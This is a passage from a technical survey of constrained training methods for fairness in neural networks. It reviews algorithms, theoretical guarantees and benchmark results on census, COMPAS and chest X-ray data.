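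The slack s ≥ 0 turns the inequality into the equation v + s = 0. The squared term damps the multiplier's oscillation, and the last term pulls θ towards z, a running average of earlier parameters. In the version that Kliachkin and colleagues used, each iteration has four steps:

1. Estimate v from a sample and set λ ← λ + η·(v + s).
2. If λ has reached a cap, reset it to 0.
3. Take one gradient step of size τ in θ and s, then set s to 0 if it has become negative.
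4. Set z ← z + β·(θ − z).

The gradient of the squared term is a product of the violation and its gradient. Estimating both factors from the same sample would correlate their errors and bias the product, so the method uses independent samples.

With the benchmark's settings (μ = 2, τ = 0.01 and β = 0.5), the smoothing has little effect. If θ moves steadily in one direction, z trails it by two steps, and the pull towards z slows the movement by only about 4%.

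### The switching subgradient method

This method has no multiplier. It dates from 1967, and Huang and Lin (2023), in *Oracle Complexity of Single-Loop Switching Subgradient Methods for Non-Smooth Weakly Convex Functional*, gave the first analysis of its speed on non-convex problems. Each iteration does one of two things:

- If the estimated violation is at most a small threshold, take a step that lowers the loss.
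- Otherwise, ignore the loss and take a step that lowers the violation.

A subgradient replaces the gradient at points where a function has a kink. At the end, the method picks one of the saved models at random.

Kliachkin and colleagues allowed different step sizes for the two kinds of step, so the ratio between the sizes influences the balance between loss and fairness, much as a penalty weight does.

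### Stochastic Ghost

Stochastic Ghost chooses its direction by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. It approximates the loss by a quadratic function and each constraint by a linear function, then finds the direction that lowers the loss most while reducing the violation by a required amount. In the benchmark, this amount was half of the violation that a step of limited size could remove. Because the requirement adapts to the current violation, the problem always has a solution.

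Suppose there is one parameter, θ, the violation is 0.2, and raising θ by 1 raises the violation by 1. Raising θ also lowers the loss, so the best direction without the constraint would be +1. The constraint requires the violation to fall to 0.1, so the method uses a direction of −0.1.

Now suppose the batches are noisy, and the estimated violation is 0.6 in half of them and −0.2 in the other half. The estimates are still unbiased, with an average of 0.2, but the chosen directions are −0.3 and +0.2, which give a biased average of −0.05 instead of −0.1.

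The method removes this bias by using batches of random size:

1. Draw a number N, where N = n has probability p₀(1 − p₀)ⁿ.
2. Sample a batch of 2^(N+1) cases and solve the small problem three times: on the whole batch and on each half.
3. Subtract the average of the two half-batch directions from the whole-batch direction, and divide by the probability of the N drawn.
4. Add the direction computed from one separate case.

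The division cancels the probability of drawing each N, so on average step 3 adds up the improvements from doubling the batch from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, and so on without end. Adding these to the direction from a single case gives the direction an infinitely large batch would give.

The drawback is a lot of noise. With p₀ = 0.4, the value in the benchmark, 64% of steps use a batch of only two or four cases. About 1% use 1,024 or more, and at 1,024 the method multiplies the difference in step 3 by about 250. Kliachkin and colleagues chose 0.4 so that the expected batch size would match the other methods'. But the expected size is infinite, because the batch size doubles each time N goes up by one while the probability falls by only 40%. It would be finite only for p₀ above one half.

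### What each algorithm assumes

In the table, a smooth function has no kinks and its gradient changes at a limited rate. A weakly convex function becomes convex when we add a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖².

| Algorithm | Loss | Constraints | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-ALM | smooth | linear in θ | gradient noise has bounded variance |
| Switching subgradient | weakly convex | weakly convex | feasible start; suitable strictly feasible points near every almost feasible one |
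| Stochastic Ghost | smooth | smooth | θ stays bounded; the estimated direction is unbiased with bounded variance; some direction always reduces the largest violations |

A network with ReLU units violates all three sets of assumptions. Its loss has kinks, so it is not smooth, and a gap between groups is not linear in θ. Weak convexity allows V-shaped kinks such as |θ| but not upside-down ones such as −|θ|, because adding a parabola does not remove the sharp peak. A gap constraint subtracts one group's loss from the other's, which turns V-shaped kinks in the subtracted loss upside down.

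Kliachkin and colleagues conclude that no existing algorithm has guarantees when the objective and constraints are non-smooth, non-convex and estimated from samples. Most of the methods they reviewed assume that the constraints can be computed exactly. Of those that allow noisy constraints, only these three handle inequality constraints.

The theoretical guarantees in newer work are still limited. *A SPIDER-type stochastic subgradient method for expectation-constrained nonconvex nonsmooth optimization* (Liu and Xu, 2025) and *Single-Loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* both assume weak convexity. In a November 2026 revision of the Ghost paper, Choudhary and colleagues prove convergence for smooth problems, but they also give a counterexample showing that a well-behaved small problem doesn't by itself ensure a usable direction estimate. Bosák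 and colleagues' method doesn't require weak convexity, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that the final model is feasible.

Bosák and colleagues also give a case in which SSL-ALM, the switching method and their own method all fail. The model is a single ReLU unit whose input starts out negative. Its output is 0 and small changes in θ don't affect it, so the gradients of the loss and the constraint are both 0 and training never changes θ. The starting point can be arbitrarily far from feasible. Ordinary gradient descent would also fail in this worst case, so the example is better evidence that a general proof is difficult than that training often fails.

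### The Oklahoma experiment

The main benchmark uses American Community Survey records for 17,917 people in Oklahoma. The task is to predict from nine features whether a person earns more than $50,000. Kliachkin and colleagues divided people into white and non-white groups and removed race from the inputs. In the white group, 30.8% earned more than $50,000, compared with 20.7% in the non-white group. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units on 80% of the data, and kept 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing.

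The constraint limited the difference between the groups' average losses to 0.005. It did not involve error rates, so the separation results measure a side effect of the constraint. The baselines were ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and SGD with a penalty on the difference in accuracy, from the Fairret software library. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Method | Separation gap, training | Separation gap, test | Error, training | Error, test |
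|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.124 ± 0.006 | 0.155 ± 0.015 | 0.186 ± 0.023 | 0.209 ± 0.019 |
| SGD with Fairret penalty | 0.128 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.028 | 0.190 ± 0.020 | 0.211 ± 0.019 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.091 ± 0.010 | 0.108 ± 0.018 | 0.208 ± 0.009 | 0.223 ± 0.013 |
| SSL-ALM without smoothing | 0.112 ± 0.024 | 0.114 ± 0.014 | 0.210 ± 0.010 | 0.244 ± 0.007 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.139 ± 0.011 | 0.168 ± 0.036 | 0.191 ± 0.020 | 0.212 ± 0.020 |
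| Stochastic Ghost | 0.103 ± 0.052 | 0.123 ± 0.059 | 0.230 ± 0.025 | 0.239 ± 0.020 |

SSL-ALM has the best result. On test data it lowered the separation gap from 0.155 to 0.108, while error rose from 0.209 to 0.223. If the runs are independent, the fall in the gap is about six times its standard error and so is unlikely to be due to chance, while the rise in error is only about twice its standard error.

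The remaining gap is large. Kliachkin and colleagues define the separation gap as the groups' average distance from the mean rate, averaged over the true positive and false positive rates. With two groups, each group's distance from the mean is half the difference between them. By this definition, a gap of 0.108 means that the groups' true positive and false positive rates differ by 0.216 on average. Even if the code did not halve the differences, they would average 0.108.

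Stochastic Ghost had a lower average gap than SGD, but its standard deviation of 0.059 means a single run could easily do worse. It also had the highest training error. In *Fairness Uncertainty Quantification*, Roy and Mohapatra (2026) stress that random training makes a model's fairness random too, and they construct confidence intervals for it. An average over ten runs can hide this variation from someone who plans to train one network and use it.

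The test results for SSL-ALM without smoothing look doubtful, so they are weak evidence about whether smoothing helps. The method's sufficiency gap rises from 0.057 on training data to 0.221 on test data, while no other method's test gap exceeds 0.07.

### How the losses became equal but the error rates did not

The switching method met the loss constraint best, but its separation gap was larger than SGD's, at 0.139 against 0.124 in training and 0.168 against 0.155 on test data. The training difference is nearly four times its standard error. The test difference is only about one standard error, so the two methods may have equally large gaps on new people.

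The most likely explanation is that the network equalised the losses by becoming less confident. With the logistic loss, a wrong prediction with a score of size r costs exactly r more than a correct one with a score of the same size. If every score has size r, then

difference in average loss = r · (difference in error rate).

Suppose the groups have error rates of 10% and 20%, and every score is 2 or −2. The groups' average losses then differ by 0.2, above the tolerance of 0.005. Dividing every score by 40 reduces the difference to 0.005 without changing any predictions. The covariance constraint for logistic regression had the same weakness.

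The benchmark results fit this explanation. An untrained network gives almost everyone a probability near one half, so its loss is about 0.7 in both groups and it nearly satisfies the constraint before training. In the validation runs, the switching method had a loss of 0.567 with the settings chosen for the main experiment, compared with 0.406 for SGD. Its predicted probabilities clustered in the middle of the range, but its training error was almost the same as SGD's. The average distance between the two groups' distributions of predictions was 0.001 in training, compared with 0.062 for SGD, as we would expect if everyone's prediction had moved towards the middle.

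Kliachkin and colleagues say that their configuration of the method favoured the loss over the constraint, but their validation results suggest the opposite.

The same software can also compare average losses separately among positives and among negatives, which is closer to separation, but the experiments didn't use this option. Separate comparisons would prevent a low loss on one label from offsetting a high loss on the other. The network could still shrink its scores, so a method that meets this constraint still needs a check on the actual error rates.

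### How much the settings matter

Kliachkin and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method on the validation data. The last column shows how far the difference in losses exceeded the tolerance.

| Method | Settings tried | Loss | Excess over tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| SSL-ALM, with and without smoothing | 12 | 0.422 to 0.456 | 0.007 to 0.028 |
| Switching subgradient | 12 | 0.409 to 0.681 | 0 to 0.027 |
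| Stochastic Ghost | 19 | 0.467 to 0.639 | 0.014 to 0.085 |
| SGD with Fairret penalty | 6 | 0.406 to 0.676 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

SSL-ALM's loss was the least sensitive to the choice of settings, though none of its settings fully met the tolerance on average. Changing the smoothing strength from 0 to 2 or 4 made almost no difference at the step sizes used in the main experiment, as expected from the 4% calculation.

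The switching method's results depended heavily on the step sizes. With a loss step of 0.05, a constraint step of 0.05 gave a loss of 0.626 and no violation. Reducing the constraint step to 0.025 lowered the loss to 0.469 but raised the excess to 0.018, almost as high as SGD's. The adaptive constraint step from Huang and Lin's theory gave a loss of 0.679, so the network had barely learned. No setting achieved both a competitive loss and a feasible model.

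Stochastic Ghost had the most settings to tune, and it is not entirely clear which ones produced the main results, because the paper's text gives 0.8 for a parameter that its appendix sets to 0.1. With the other settings unchanged, the validation loss was 0.612 at 0.8 and 0.475 at 0.1, so the method's poor accuracy may partly reflect a bad choice of settings.

### Five groups in Virginia

A second experiment used income data from Virginia and divided people into five groups by marital status. Each group's average loss had to be within 0.05 of the mean across the groups. Ordinary SGD broke this limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. SGD with a penalty met all the constraints in training but eventually broke the one for divorced people on test data. All three constrained algorithms lowered the loss while staying within the limits. Kliachkin and colleagues describe the algorithms'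 overall performance as comparable to that of SGD with a penalty.

The penalty needed careful tuning. On validation data, a weight of 0.3 left an excess of 0.030. Increasing the weight to 0.4 cut the excess to 0.001 but raised the loss from 0.475 to 0.512. A weight of 0.5 raised the loss further, to 0.550. All four SSL-ALM settings gave losses between 0.530 and 0.542, with an excess of at most 0.001.

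This supports the earlier argument that constraints are easier to tune, at least for SSL-ALM. But the best penalty weight, which takes a search to find, gave a lower loss than every SSL-ALM setting at about the same violation. Kliachkin and colleagues don't report error rates by group for Virginia, so we can't tell from this experiment whether any of the methods moved closer to separation.

### More groups and more constraints

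Bosák and colleagues repeated the comparison on two larger census datasets. One covered 98,925 people in Florida, divided into six groups by sex and marital status. The other covered 60,000 people in the Netherlands, divided into 18 groups by sex and age, and the task was to predict whether someone has a high-level profession. The constraints limited the difference in average loss between any two groups to 0.1, which gave 30 constraints for Florida and 306 for the Netherlands.

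The paper's own method, SPBM, multiplies λ by a factor instead of adding to it. The factor is above 1 when a constraint is violated and below 1 when it is more than met. The unconstrained baseline was Adam, a widely used variant of SGD.

| Method | Florida: loss | Florida: excess | Netherlands: loss | Netherlands: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.305 | 0.210 | 0.394 | 0.497 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.351 | 0.000 | 0.478 | 0.003 |
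| SPBM | 0.350 | 0.002 | 0.470 | 0.006 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.623 | 0.000 | 0.669 | 0.000 |

The switching method again satisfied the constraints, but its loss shows that the model had learned little, since predicting a probability of one half for everyone gives a loss of 0.693. SSL-ALM and SPBM came close to meeting hundreds of constraints with a moderate increase in loss. All these results are on training data, because Bosák and colleagues used the full datasets for training and for choosing the settings. They also averaged the gaps over five runs before computing the excess, so individual runs may have violated the constraints by more.

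The obstacle to constrained training was the small amount of data in each batch. The census batches contained at most 72 people, so in the Dutch experiment each of the 18 groups had at most four. Four people are enough for a very noisy estimate of a group's average loss, but if none of them has a positive label, they give no estimate of its true positive rate. Computing time was not an obstacle. On an image dataset with 100 classes, SSL-ALM took about two seconds per pass through the data with either 100 or 9,900 constraints, compared with 1.7 seconds for Adam.

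## What does theory guarantee for constrained networks?

The multiplier methods met their tolerances in some experiments and missed them in others, so it would help to know when they are guaranteed to meet them. A full guarantee must show that the duality gap is small, that training gets close to the best value reachable through multipliers, and that the final model is feasible. The duality gap is the best understood of these. Most theorems assume that training succeeds, and results on the feasibility of a single final model need strong conditions.

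### Hardness without a network

Some of the difficulty arises even for linear predictors. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) consider a learner that must keep the gap between groups below 1/8 for both error rates. Its hinge loss must also be within 1/8 of the lowest achieved by any linear score whose predictions satisfy separation exactly. They prove that this takes exponential time in the worst case, provided that refuting random K-XOR formulas is hard. Refuting such a formula means certifying that a random system of parity equations has no near-solution, and nobody has proved that this is hard.

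The argument starts from a problem already known to be hard under that assumption, which is to find a rule that clearly beats guessing on data where some linear rule makes few errors. Woodworth and colleagues use these data as one group and add a second group with only two kinds of people. They set the proportions so that a classifier with a low loss and small gaps has to do better than guessing in the first group too. If the best linear rule errs on 10% of the first group, such a classifier errs on at most about 46% of it, which beats guessing by enough to solve the original problem.

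The theorem covers learners that can return any function, including a randomised one, so switching to a neural network doesn't help in the worst case. Real data may be much easier.

Woodworth and colleagues also propose a weaker criterion that is easy to train for, called equalised correlations:

cov(f, s)·var(y) = cov(f, y)·cov(y, s).

For a linear score, this constraint is a single linear equation in θ. It is equivalent to separation if the features, group and label are jointly Gaussian, which is impossible with a binary label.

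### Why a rich model class has a small duality gap

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* that, for sufficiently rich model classes, the duality gap can be small even when the losses are not convex. The earlier example with three classifiers helps show why. No penalty weight selected the best feasible classifier, but a random half-and-half mixture of classifiers A and C met the tolerance with a lower error than that classifier.

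A rich enough class contains a deterministic classifier that matches the random mixture of A and C. It uses A's predictions in one region of the feature space and C's in the rest. If no single combination of feature values has positive probability, a theorem of Lyapunov guarantees that we can choose the regions so that each contains half of every relevant quantity, including each classifier's false positives in each group. The combined classifier then has the same error and gap as the random mixture, but it gives people with identical features the same prediction. Because we can combine any two models this way in any proportion, the trade-off curve is convex, without the dents that multipliers miss.

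The condition on the features fails for some common datasets. The COMPAS models of Zafar and colleagues used only five features, and many defendants have the same values for all five. A deterministic classifier must treat those defendants the same, so it can't splice them. The regions may also be very irregular, depending for example on the last digit of someone's income, and a real network can only approximate them.

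### The terms of the bound

The theorem compares the best constrained loss in the population with the best value reachable through multipliers on the training data. With high probability,

difference ≤ (1 + Λ)·(M·ν + ζ).

- **M·ν is the approximation term.** Take any weighted average of models in the class, or a limit of such averages. Some single model is within an average distance of ν from it. M is the steepest slope of any of the losses. A larger network lowers ν.
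- **ζ is the sampling term.** It is the largest difference, over all models, between an average loss on the sample and in the population. It falls roughly as 1/√N and rises with the complexity of the class. For a true positive rate, N counts only the positives in that group.
- **Λ measures how demanding the constraints are.** It is the largest sum of the optimal multipliers. It is at most B/ξ, where B is the largest possible loss and ξ is the slack that some model leaves in every constraint.

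For separation, a classifier that predicts negative for everyone has no gap between groups, so it satisfies the constraint with slack ε. The upper bound on Λ is about 20B when ε = 0.05 and about 100B when ε = 0.01, so a stricter tolerance loosens the guarantee.

A larger network also raises ζ. One of the paper's formulas for ζ uses the VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which a class can produce every possible pattern of predictions. With 10,000 relevant cases, a VC dimension of 100, losses between 0 and 1 and a failure probability of 1%, ζ is 0.32, far above any useful tolerance. An over-parameterised network that can fit any labelling of its training data has a VC dimension of at least N, and the formula then gives a ζ above 1. Other measures of complexity can give smaller values, but the theorem mainly explains why the duality gap should be small and doesn't certify a particular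 network.

### Step functions and imperfect minimisation

The approximation term requires losses with a bounded slope, which rules out the error rate because it has a jump. Replacing the jump with a scaled sigmoid σ(αr) gives a slope of at most α/4, which is 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid and 12.5 for α = 50. At α = 50, keeping M·ν below 0.01 requires ν below 0.0008. Steeper surrogates approximate the error rate better but weaken this guarantee.

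Chamon and colleagues connect the surrogate to the true rates with a margin assumption, which requires each relevant training case to have a score at least τ from the threshold for every value of the multipliers. Minimising the surrogate Lagrangian then comes within 2Λ′·(1 − σ(ατ)) of minimising the true one, where Λ′ is the sum of the current multipliers. With α = 50 and τ = 0.06, this bound is about 0.09Λ′. The assumption will usually fail for at least a few cases, as will the similar condition in the theorem of Khatti and colleagues.

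The accompanying algorithm also assumes that each round minimises the Lagrangian to within some error ρ, which appears in the guarantee. For a network, we can compute the value that training reached but not the true minimum, so ρ is unknown. The hardness result implies that no fast method can make ρ small on every dataset, unless it also requires an exponentially large network or training set. The assumption may still be reasonable for typical data, where gradient descent often reaches a very low loss, but we have no way to check it.

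### When the best multipliers give an infeasible model

Even a tiny duality gap and perfect minimisation don't ensure a feasible model. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10 and only three networks are available:

| Network | Error | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.100 | −0.20 |
| R | 0.101 | 0 |

Only R is feasible, so the best constrained error is 0.101. The constraint has two sides, each with its own multiplier. Raising the multiplier that penalises P lowers the Lagrangian at Q by more than it raises it at P, and raising the other multiplier does the same with P and Q swapped. The Lagrangian's minimum is therefore highest, at 0.100, when both multipliers are 0. The duality gap is only 0.001, but the minimisers are P and Q, which each have twice the permitted fairness gap. No choice of multipliers makes R the minimiser.

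Chamon and colleagues state that at least one minimiser at the best multipliers is feasible, up to sampling error. This is true with a single constraint, because the minimisers' average violation can't be positive, so at least one of them must meet the limit. But limiting a gap in both directions takes two constraints, and the minimisers can meet both on average while every individual model violates one of them. A richer class of models doesn't necessarily help. If we added thousands of networks to the example, all with errors above 0.100, P and Q would still be the minimisers.

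The problem also occurs in practice. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) tracked a model under several fairness constraints after its accuracy had settled. Every constraint but one failed in 30% to 45% of iterations, and at least one constraint failed in 85% of the iterations shown, so stopping at an arbitrary point would usually have produced an infeasible model.

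Elenter and colleagues then give conditions under which every minimiser at the best multipliers is nearly feasible. The main one is that the training loss is strongly convex in the model's output, though not necessarily in θ. This rules out ties between very different models, like the one in the example above. If P and Q had equal losses, averaging their outputs would give a lower loss than either, and a rich class would contain a network close to that average.

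Let v be the vector of constraint values for such a minimiser, and v* the same vector for the ideal solution, which is feasible. Then

‖v − v*‖² ≤ 2bMν·(1 + Λ)·(1 + √(b/a))²,

where Λ is now the sum of the best multipliers for the network class, and a and b are the smallest and largest curvature of the Lagrangian's minimum as the multipliers vary near their best values. The bound on the violation shrinks only as the square root of ν. Even with M, Λ, a and b all equal to 1, ν = 0.001 allows a violation of 0.13, and a limit of 0.05 would require ν to be below 0.00016.

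Separation doesn't fit these conditions well. The constraints must also be convex in the model's output, but a step function isn't. Both sides of a gap can be convex only if the gap is linear in the output, as with average scores, and equal average scores don't ensure equal error rates. The paper's later assumptions also require the constraints to have linearly independent derivatives, but the two sides of a gap have opposite derivatives. To meet this requirement, we would have to know in advance which side matters and drop the other. The result is a plausible explanation of why the last model often works when constraints limit average losses, but weaker support for relying on the last model under true error rates.

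Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, drop the convexity requirement. They point out that the best multipliers determine only an average of constraint values over several models, and they define a "closure-realization gap" that measures how far this average can be from the constraint values of single optimal models. If the gap is zero, enough data leads to a single model that is feasible and near-optimal. Otherwise, a constraint violation up to the size of the gap may remain however much data we collect. One sufficient condition for a zero gap is that the Lagrangian's minimum, as a function of the multipliers, has no kink at its peak, but the example with P and Q doesn't meet this condition.

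The theorem covers kernel models, which build a function from measures of similarity between cases, and it requires a further assumption about how the minimisers behave as the sample grows. Rahimi and colleagues do not extend it to networks, and they warn that convex surrogates have no general guarantee of feasibility for equalised odds.

### A guarantee that survives ordinary training

A randomised classifier avoids the problem, and part of its guarantee needs very few assumptions. Each multiplier update raises λ by at least η_λ times the violation. Adding up T updates from a start of λ = 0 gives

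average violation ≤ λ_T / (η_λ·T),

where λ_T is the final multiplier. If λ ends at 2 after 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.1, the average violation is at most 0.02. A classifier that picks one of the 1,000 models at random for each prediction therefore exceeds the tolerance by at most 0.02 on the training data.

This inequality requires only that λ is updated using the true rates on the full training set and that the method doesn't cap λ. It holds without convexity or smooth rates, however poorly each round minimised the Lagrangian. Chamon and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form for randomised classifiers, with an added sampling term. However, the inequality doesn't limit the loss, and it is uninformative if λ grows in proportion to T, as it would if training never found a feasible model.

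### Why exact equality is harder

Strict separation is an equality constraint, so the guarantees above do not apply, because they need a model that meets every constraint with some slack. Squaring the gap and requiring Δ² ≤ 0 also leaves no slack. A very small tolerance restores some but can make the problem numerically unstable.

*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, published in November 2025, identifies a deeper difference between inequality and equality constraints. We can make an inequality's limit slightly stricter for an ideal model, so that a network close to that model still meets the original limit. Because an equality has no stricter version, a network that approximates an exactly fair model will usually miss the target slightly, and the nearest network that hits it may have very different parameters.

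The paper's theorem has an extra term for this:

difference ≤ (1 + Λ₁)·M·ν + M·K·R(ν) + (1 + Λ₂)·ζ.

Λ₁ and Λ₂ are again sums of optimal multipliers, K bounds how fast the network's output changes with θ, and R(ν) is the greatest distance from a nearly feasible θ to the closest exactly feasible one. R(ν) is 0 when ν is 0 and never decreases as ν grows, although the text calls it decreasing.

R(ν) can jump when we accept a slightly larger gap. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its gap is 0 only at θ = 0 but dips to 0.01 at θ = 10. If we accept only gaps below 0.01, all the nearly feasible values of θ may be close to 0. If we also accept a gap of 0.01, θ = 10 qualifies and R becomes at least 10. A network's gap can easily have many such dips, and ordinary training does not limit R.

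The theorem also assumes that the model can produce every sufficiently small combination of gaps around 0, both in the population and on the training data. Gaps in true error rates can't meet this assumption on a finite sample, because they take only finitely many values. In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, one group has two cases with a given label and the other has three. The possible rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second, so they match only at 0 or 1. The theorem can therefore apply only when a smooth surrogate replaces the true rates.

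The algorithm gives each equality one multiplier, which may be negative, so separation between two groups needs two multipliers instead of four. The update is λ ← λ + η_λ·Δ, with no cut-off at 0. Without the cut-off, the earlier inequality becomes an exact equation. If λ starts at 0, the average signed gap over all T updates is λ_T/(η_λ·T). The paper's own convergence theorem covers only the average value of the Lagrangian and doesn't show that any single model is feasible.

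The experiments used a single gradient step instead of full minimisation. On ten random splits of COMPAS, with demographic parity as the constraint, the equality version left about the same disparity between groups as the version with a tolerance of 0.0001. A tolerance of 0.01 left noticeably more disparity. Another version fixed the share of positive predictions in every group at a chosen value. A target of 0.5 did not reduce accuracy compared with demographic parity, while targets of 0.1 and 0.9 produced nearly constant classifiers.

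These results show that the method can work for a single smoothed rate, but they don't test separation. The benefit on new data is also likely to be small, because with 500 people in a group, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.022, more than twice the looser tolerance.

### A proof for very wide networks

*Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (Chen, Wang and Kolar, 2020) removes the assumption of near-perfect minimisation. Its proof covers stochastic gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units. As in the proxy-Lagrangian method, the updates to θ use a convex surrogate, while the updates to λ use the true rates.

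The proof relies on the network staying almost linear in its trained weights. Training changes only the weights into the hidden units and keeps them within a total distance D of their random starting values. In a wide network with m hidden units, each unit's weights usually move only about D/√m, so few units switch between on and off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the score is linear in θ, so a convex loss of the score is also convex in θ. Gradient descent therefore behaves almost as it would for logistic regression on a large set of random features.

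After T steps, with every multiplier capped at κ, the bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

- excess loss: κ·D^(3/2)/√T + κ·D^(5/2)/m^(1/4)
- constraint violation: D^(3/2)/√T + D²/κ + D^(5/2)/m^(1/4).

Both bounds describe a classifier that picks one of the T networks at random. Raising the cap κ reduces the violation but increases the excess loss. The width matters most, because the fourth root means that halving the last term takes 16 times as many units. With D = 10 and a constant of 1, reducing that term to 0.05 would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ units. With the same values, the term is 84 for the 201 units used in the paper's experiment, while the gap between two rates can't exceed 1.

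Ordinary networks also learn features that differ substantially from their random starting points, and the restriction to a small distance D is meant to prevent this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may be impractical and that near-linear behaviour may not explain why networks succeed.

Fairness constraints raise a further problem for the theorem, which compares the loss with that of the best model that satisfies the surrogate constraints. In the paper's equal-opportunity example, no model can satisfy both sides of the surrogate constraints at once, as with the hinge described earlier, and this undermines both bounds.

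The experiment is still informative about randomisation. It used 6,172 COMPAS records, 70% of them for training, and required equal true positive rates for Black and white defendants. Each gap is the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants.

| Model used | Test accuracy | Gap, training | Gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 65.6% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Last network | 67.2% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
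| Saved network with the lowest loss | 66.7% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Random choice among saved networks | 63.4% | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Mixture of two saved networks | 66.0% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The last network had a larger gap than the unconstrained one, which can happen when training oscillates. The mixture of two networks removed the gap on training data without reducing accuracy, but a third of the original gap remained on test data. The single saved network did worse than the mixture, but Chen and colleagues chose it only by its loss, while Cotter and colleagues also considered the constraint violation.

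The oscillation alone doesn't show that there is no single network for training to settle on. Chen and colleagues take it as a sign that there may be none, but plain updates also oscillated in the cosine example of Ramirez and colleagues, which has a single solution.

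## Does separation reached in training hold on new data?

A classifier can satisfy separation on its training data and violate it on new data. In the COMPAS experiment by Chen and colleagues, a mixture of two networks had no gap in true positive rates between groups on the training data but a gap of 0.07 on the test data. Such a difference can mean that the model has overfitted, so it performs better on its training cases than on new ones, or that the test set is too small to measure the gap accurately. Overfitting is a particular problem for large networks, because a network that classifies every training case correctly already satisfies an error-rate constraint, so the constraint has no effect. The more successful remedies stop the network from fitting every training label, or adjust a small part of the model on balanced or held-out data.

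### Why a perfect fit switches the constraint off

Suppose an over-parameterised network fits every label in the first worked example, where half of group A and a quarter of group B are positive. The true positive rate is then 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups, so both gaps are 0. On new people, the network might find 90% of the positives in group A and 70% in group B, and we could not detect this gap from the training error rates.

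Once the predicted probabilities are close to 1 for every positive training case and close to 0 for every negative one, a Lagrange multiplier falls with every update until it reaches 0. A fixed penalty keeps its weight but has almost no gradient. The log-sigmoid difference also has little effect, because it reweights the negatives, and every case already has almost no loss.

Demographic parity is an exception, as Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*. In the example, a network that fits every training label predicts a positive for 50% of group A and 25% of group B. It has to misclassify some training cases to bring this gap of 0.25 within the tolerance, so the constraint stays active however large the network is.

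Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) put the argument in more general terms in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. They split a group's error on new data into label noise, bias (errors that the model tends to make whichever training sample it gets) and variance (errors that depend on the sample). In simple models, noise and bias dominate. Both also cause errors on the training data, so constraining the training gap helps. For a large image network with one label per image, Zietlow and colleagues take noise and bias to be about 0, which leaves

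gap on new data ≈ |variance in group A − variance in group B|.

A training set with no errors gives no estimate of either variance.

The assumption about bias is too strong. Mao, Deng and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023). Its accuracy was only 27% in the worst of the four groups defined by hair colour and sex. If the most common prediction across training samples were correct for every image, the average error couldn't exceed 50%, so some of these errors must be systematic. The practical conclusion still holds, because the training gap is 0 after a perfect fit either way.

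Zietlow and colleagues also note that the argument fails when several people label the same image and disagree, because no network can fit all the labels. The same problem is common in tabular data. Many defendants in the COMPAS data share the same few features but have different outcomes, so even a very large network makes training errors. A constraint that works on COMPAS may therefore have no effect on photographs.

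### Chest X-rays and faces

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested fairness penalties on large image networks in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. Their main dataset was CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays with labels for five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. They trained on 80% of 223,413 images and used the rest for validation. A separate test set had 234 images labelled by radiologists.

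The fairness measure is the difference between men and women in the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random image with the condition gets a higher score than a random image without it. The table gives the size of this difference, averaged over the five conditions.

| Penalty | Images used for the penalty | Gap, training | Gap, validation | Gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
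| Equalised odds | training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity | training | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss | training | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | validation | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Demographic parity | validation | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |
| Equal loss | validation | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |

The equalised odds penalty nearly doubled the test gap. Moving the penalties to held-out images didn't help, since all three versions had a larger test gap than the network without a penalty. Cherepanova and colleagues concluded that large networks overfit fairness objectives, including those applied to held-out data.

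Face recognition experiments compared accuracy for men and women. One method required the network to distinguish women from one another by a wider margin during training. This cut the accuracy gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training set, but raised it from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of people the network had never seen. An equal-loss penalty on a smaller network closed the training gap but greatly reduced training accuracy, and it narrowed the gap for new people only from 4.6 to 4.3 points. Identifying a person is not binary classification, so these results are only indirect evidence about separation.

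### Problems with the X-ray evidence

The test set is too small to support the comparison between 0.047 and 0.087. It contains about 129 men and 105 women. Suppose 15 men and 15 women have a given condition and the true AUC is 0.8 for both sexes. By a standard approximation, each measured AUC then has a standard error of about 0.07, and chance alone produces an average absolute gap of about 0.08. Testing both networks on the same images removes some of this noise from the comparison, but probably not enough.

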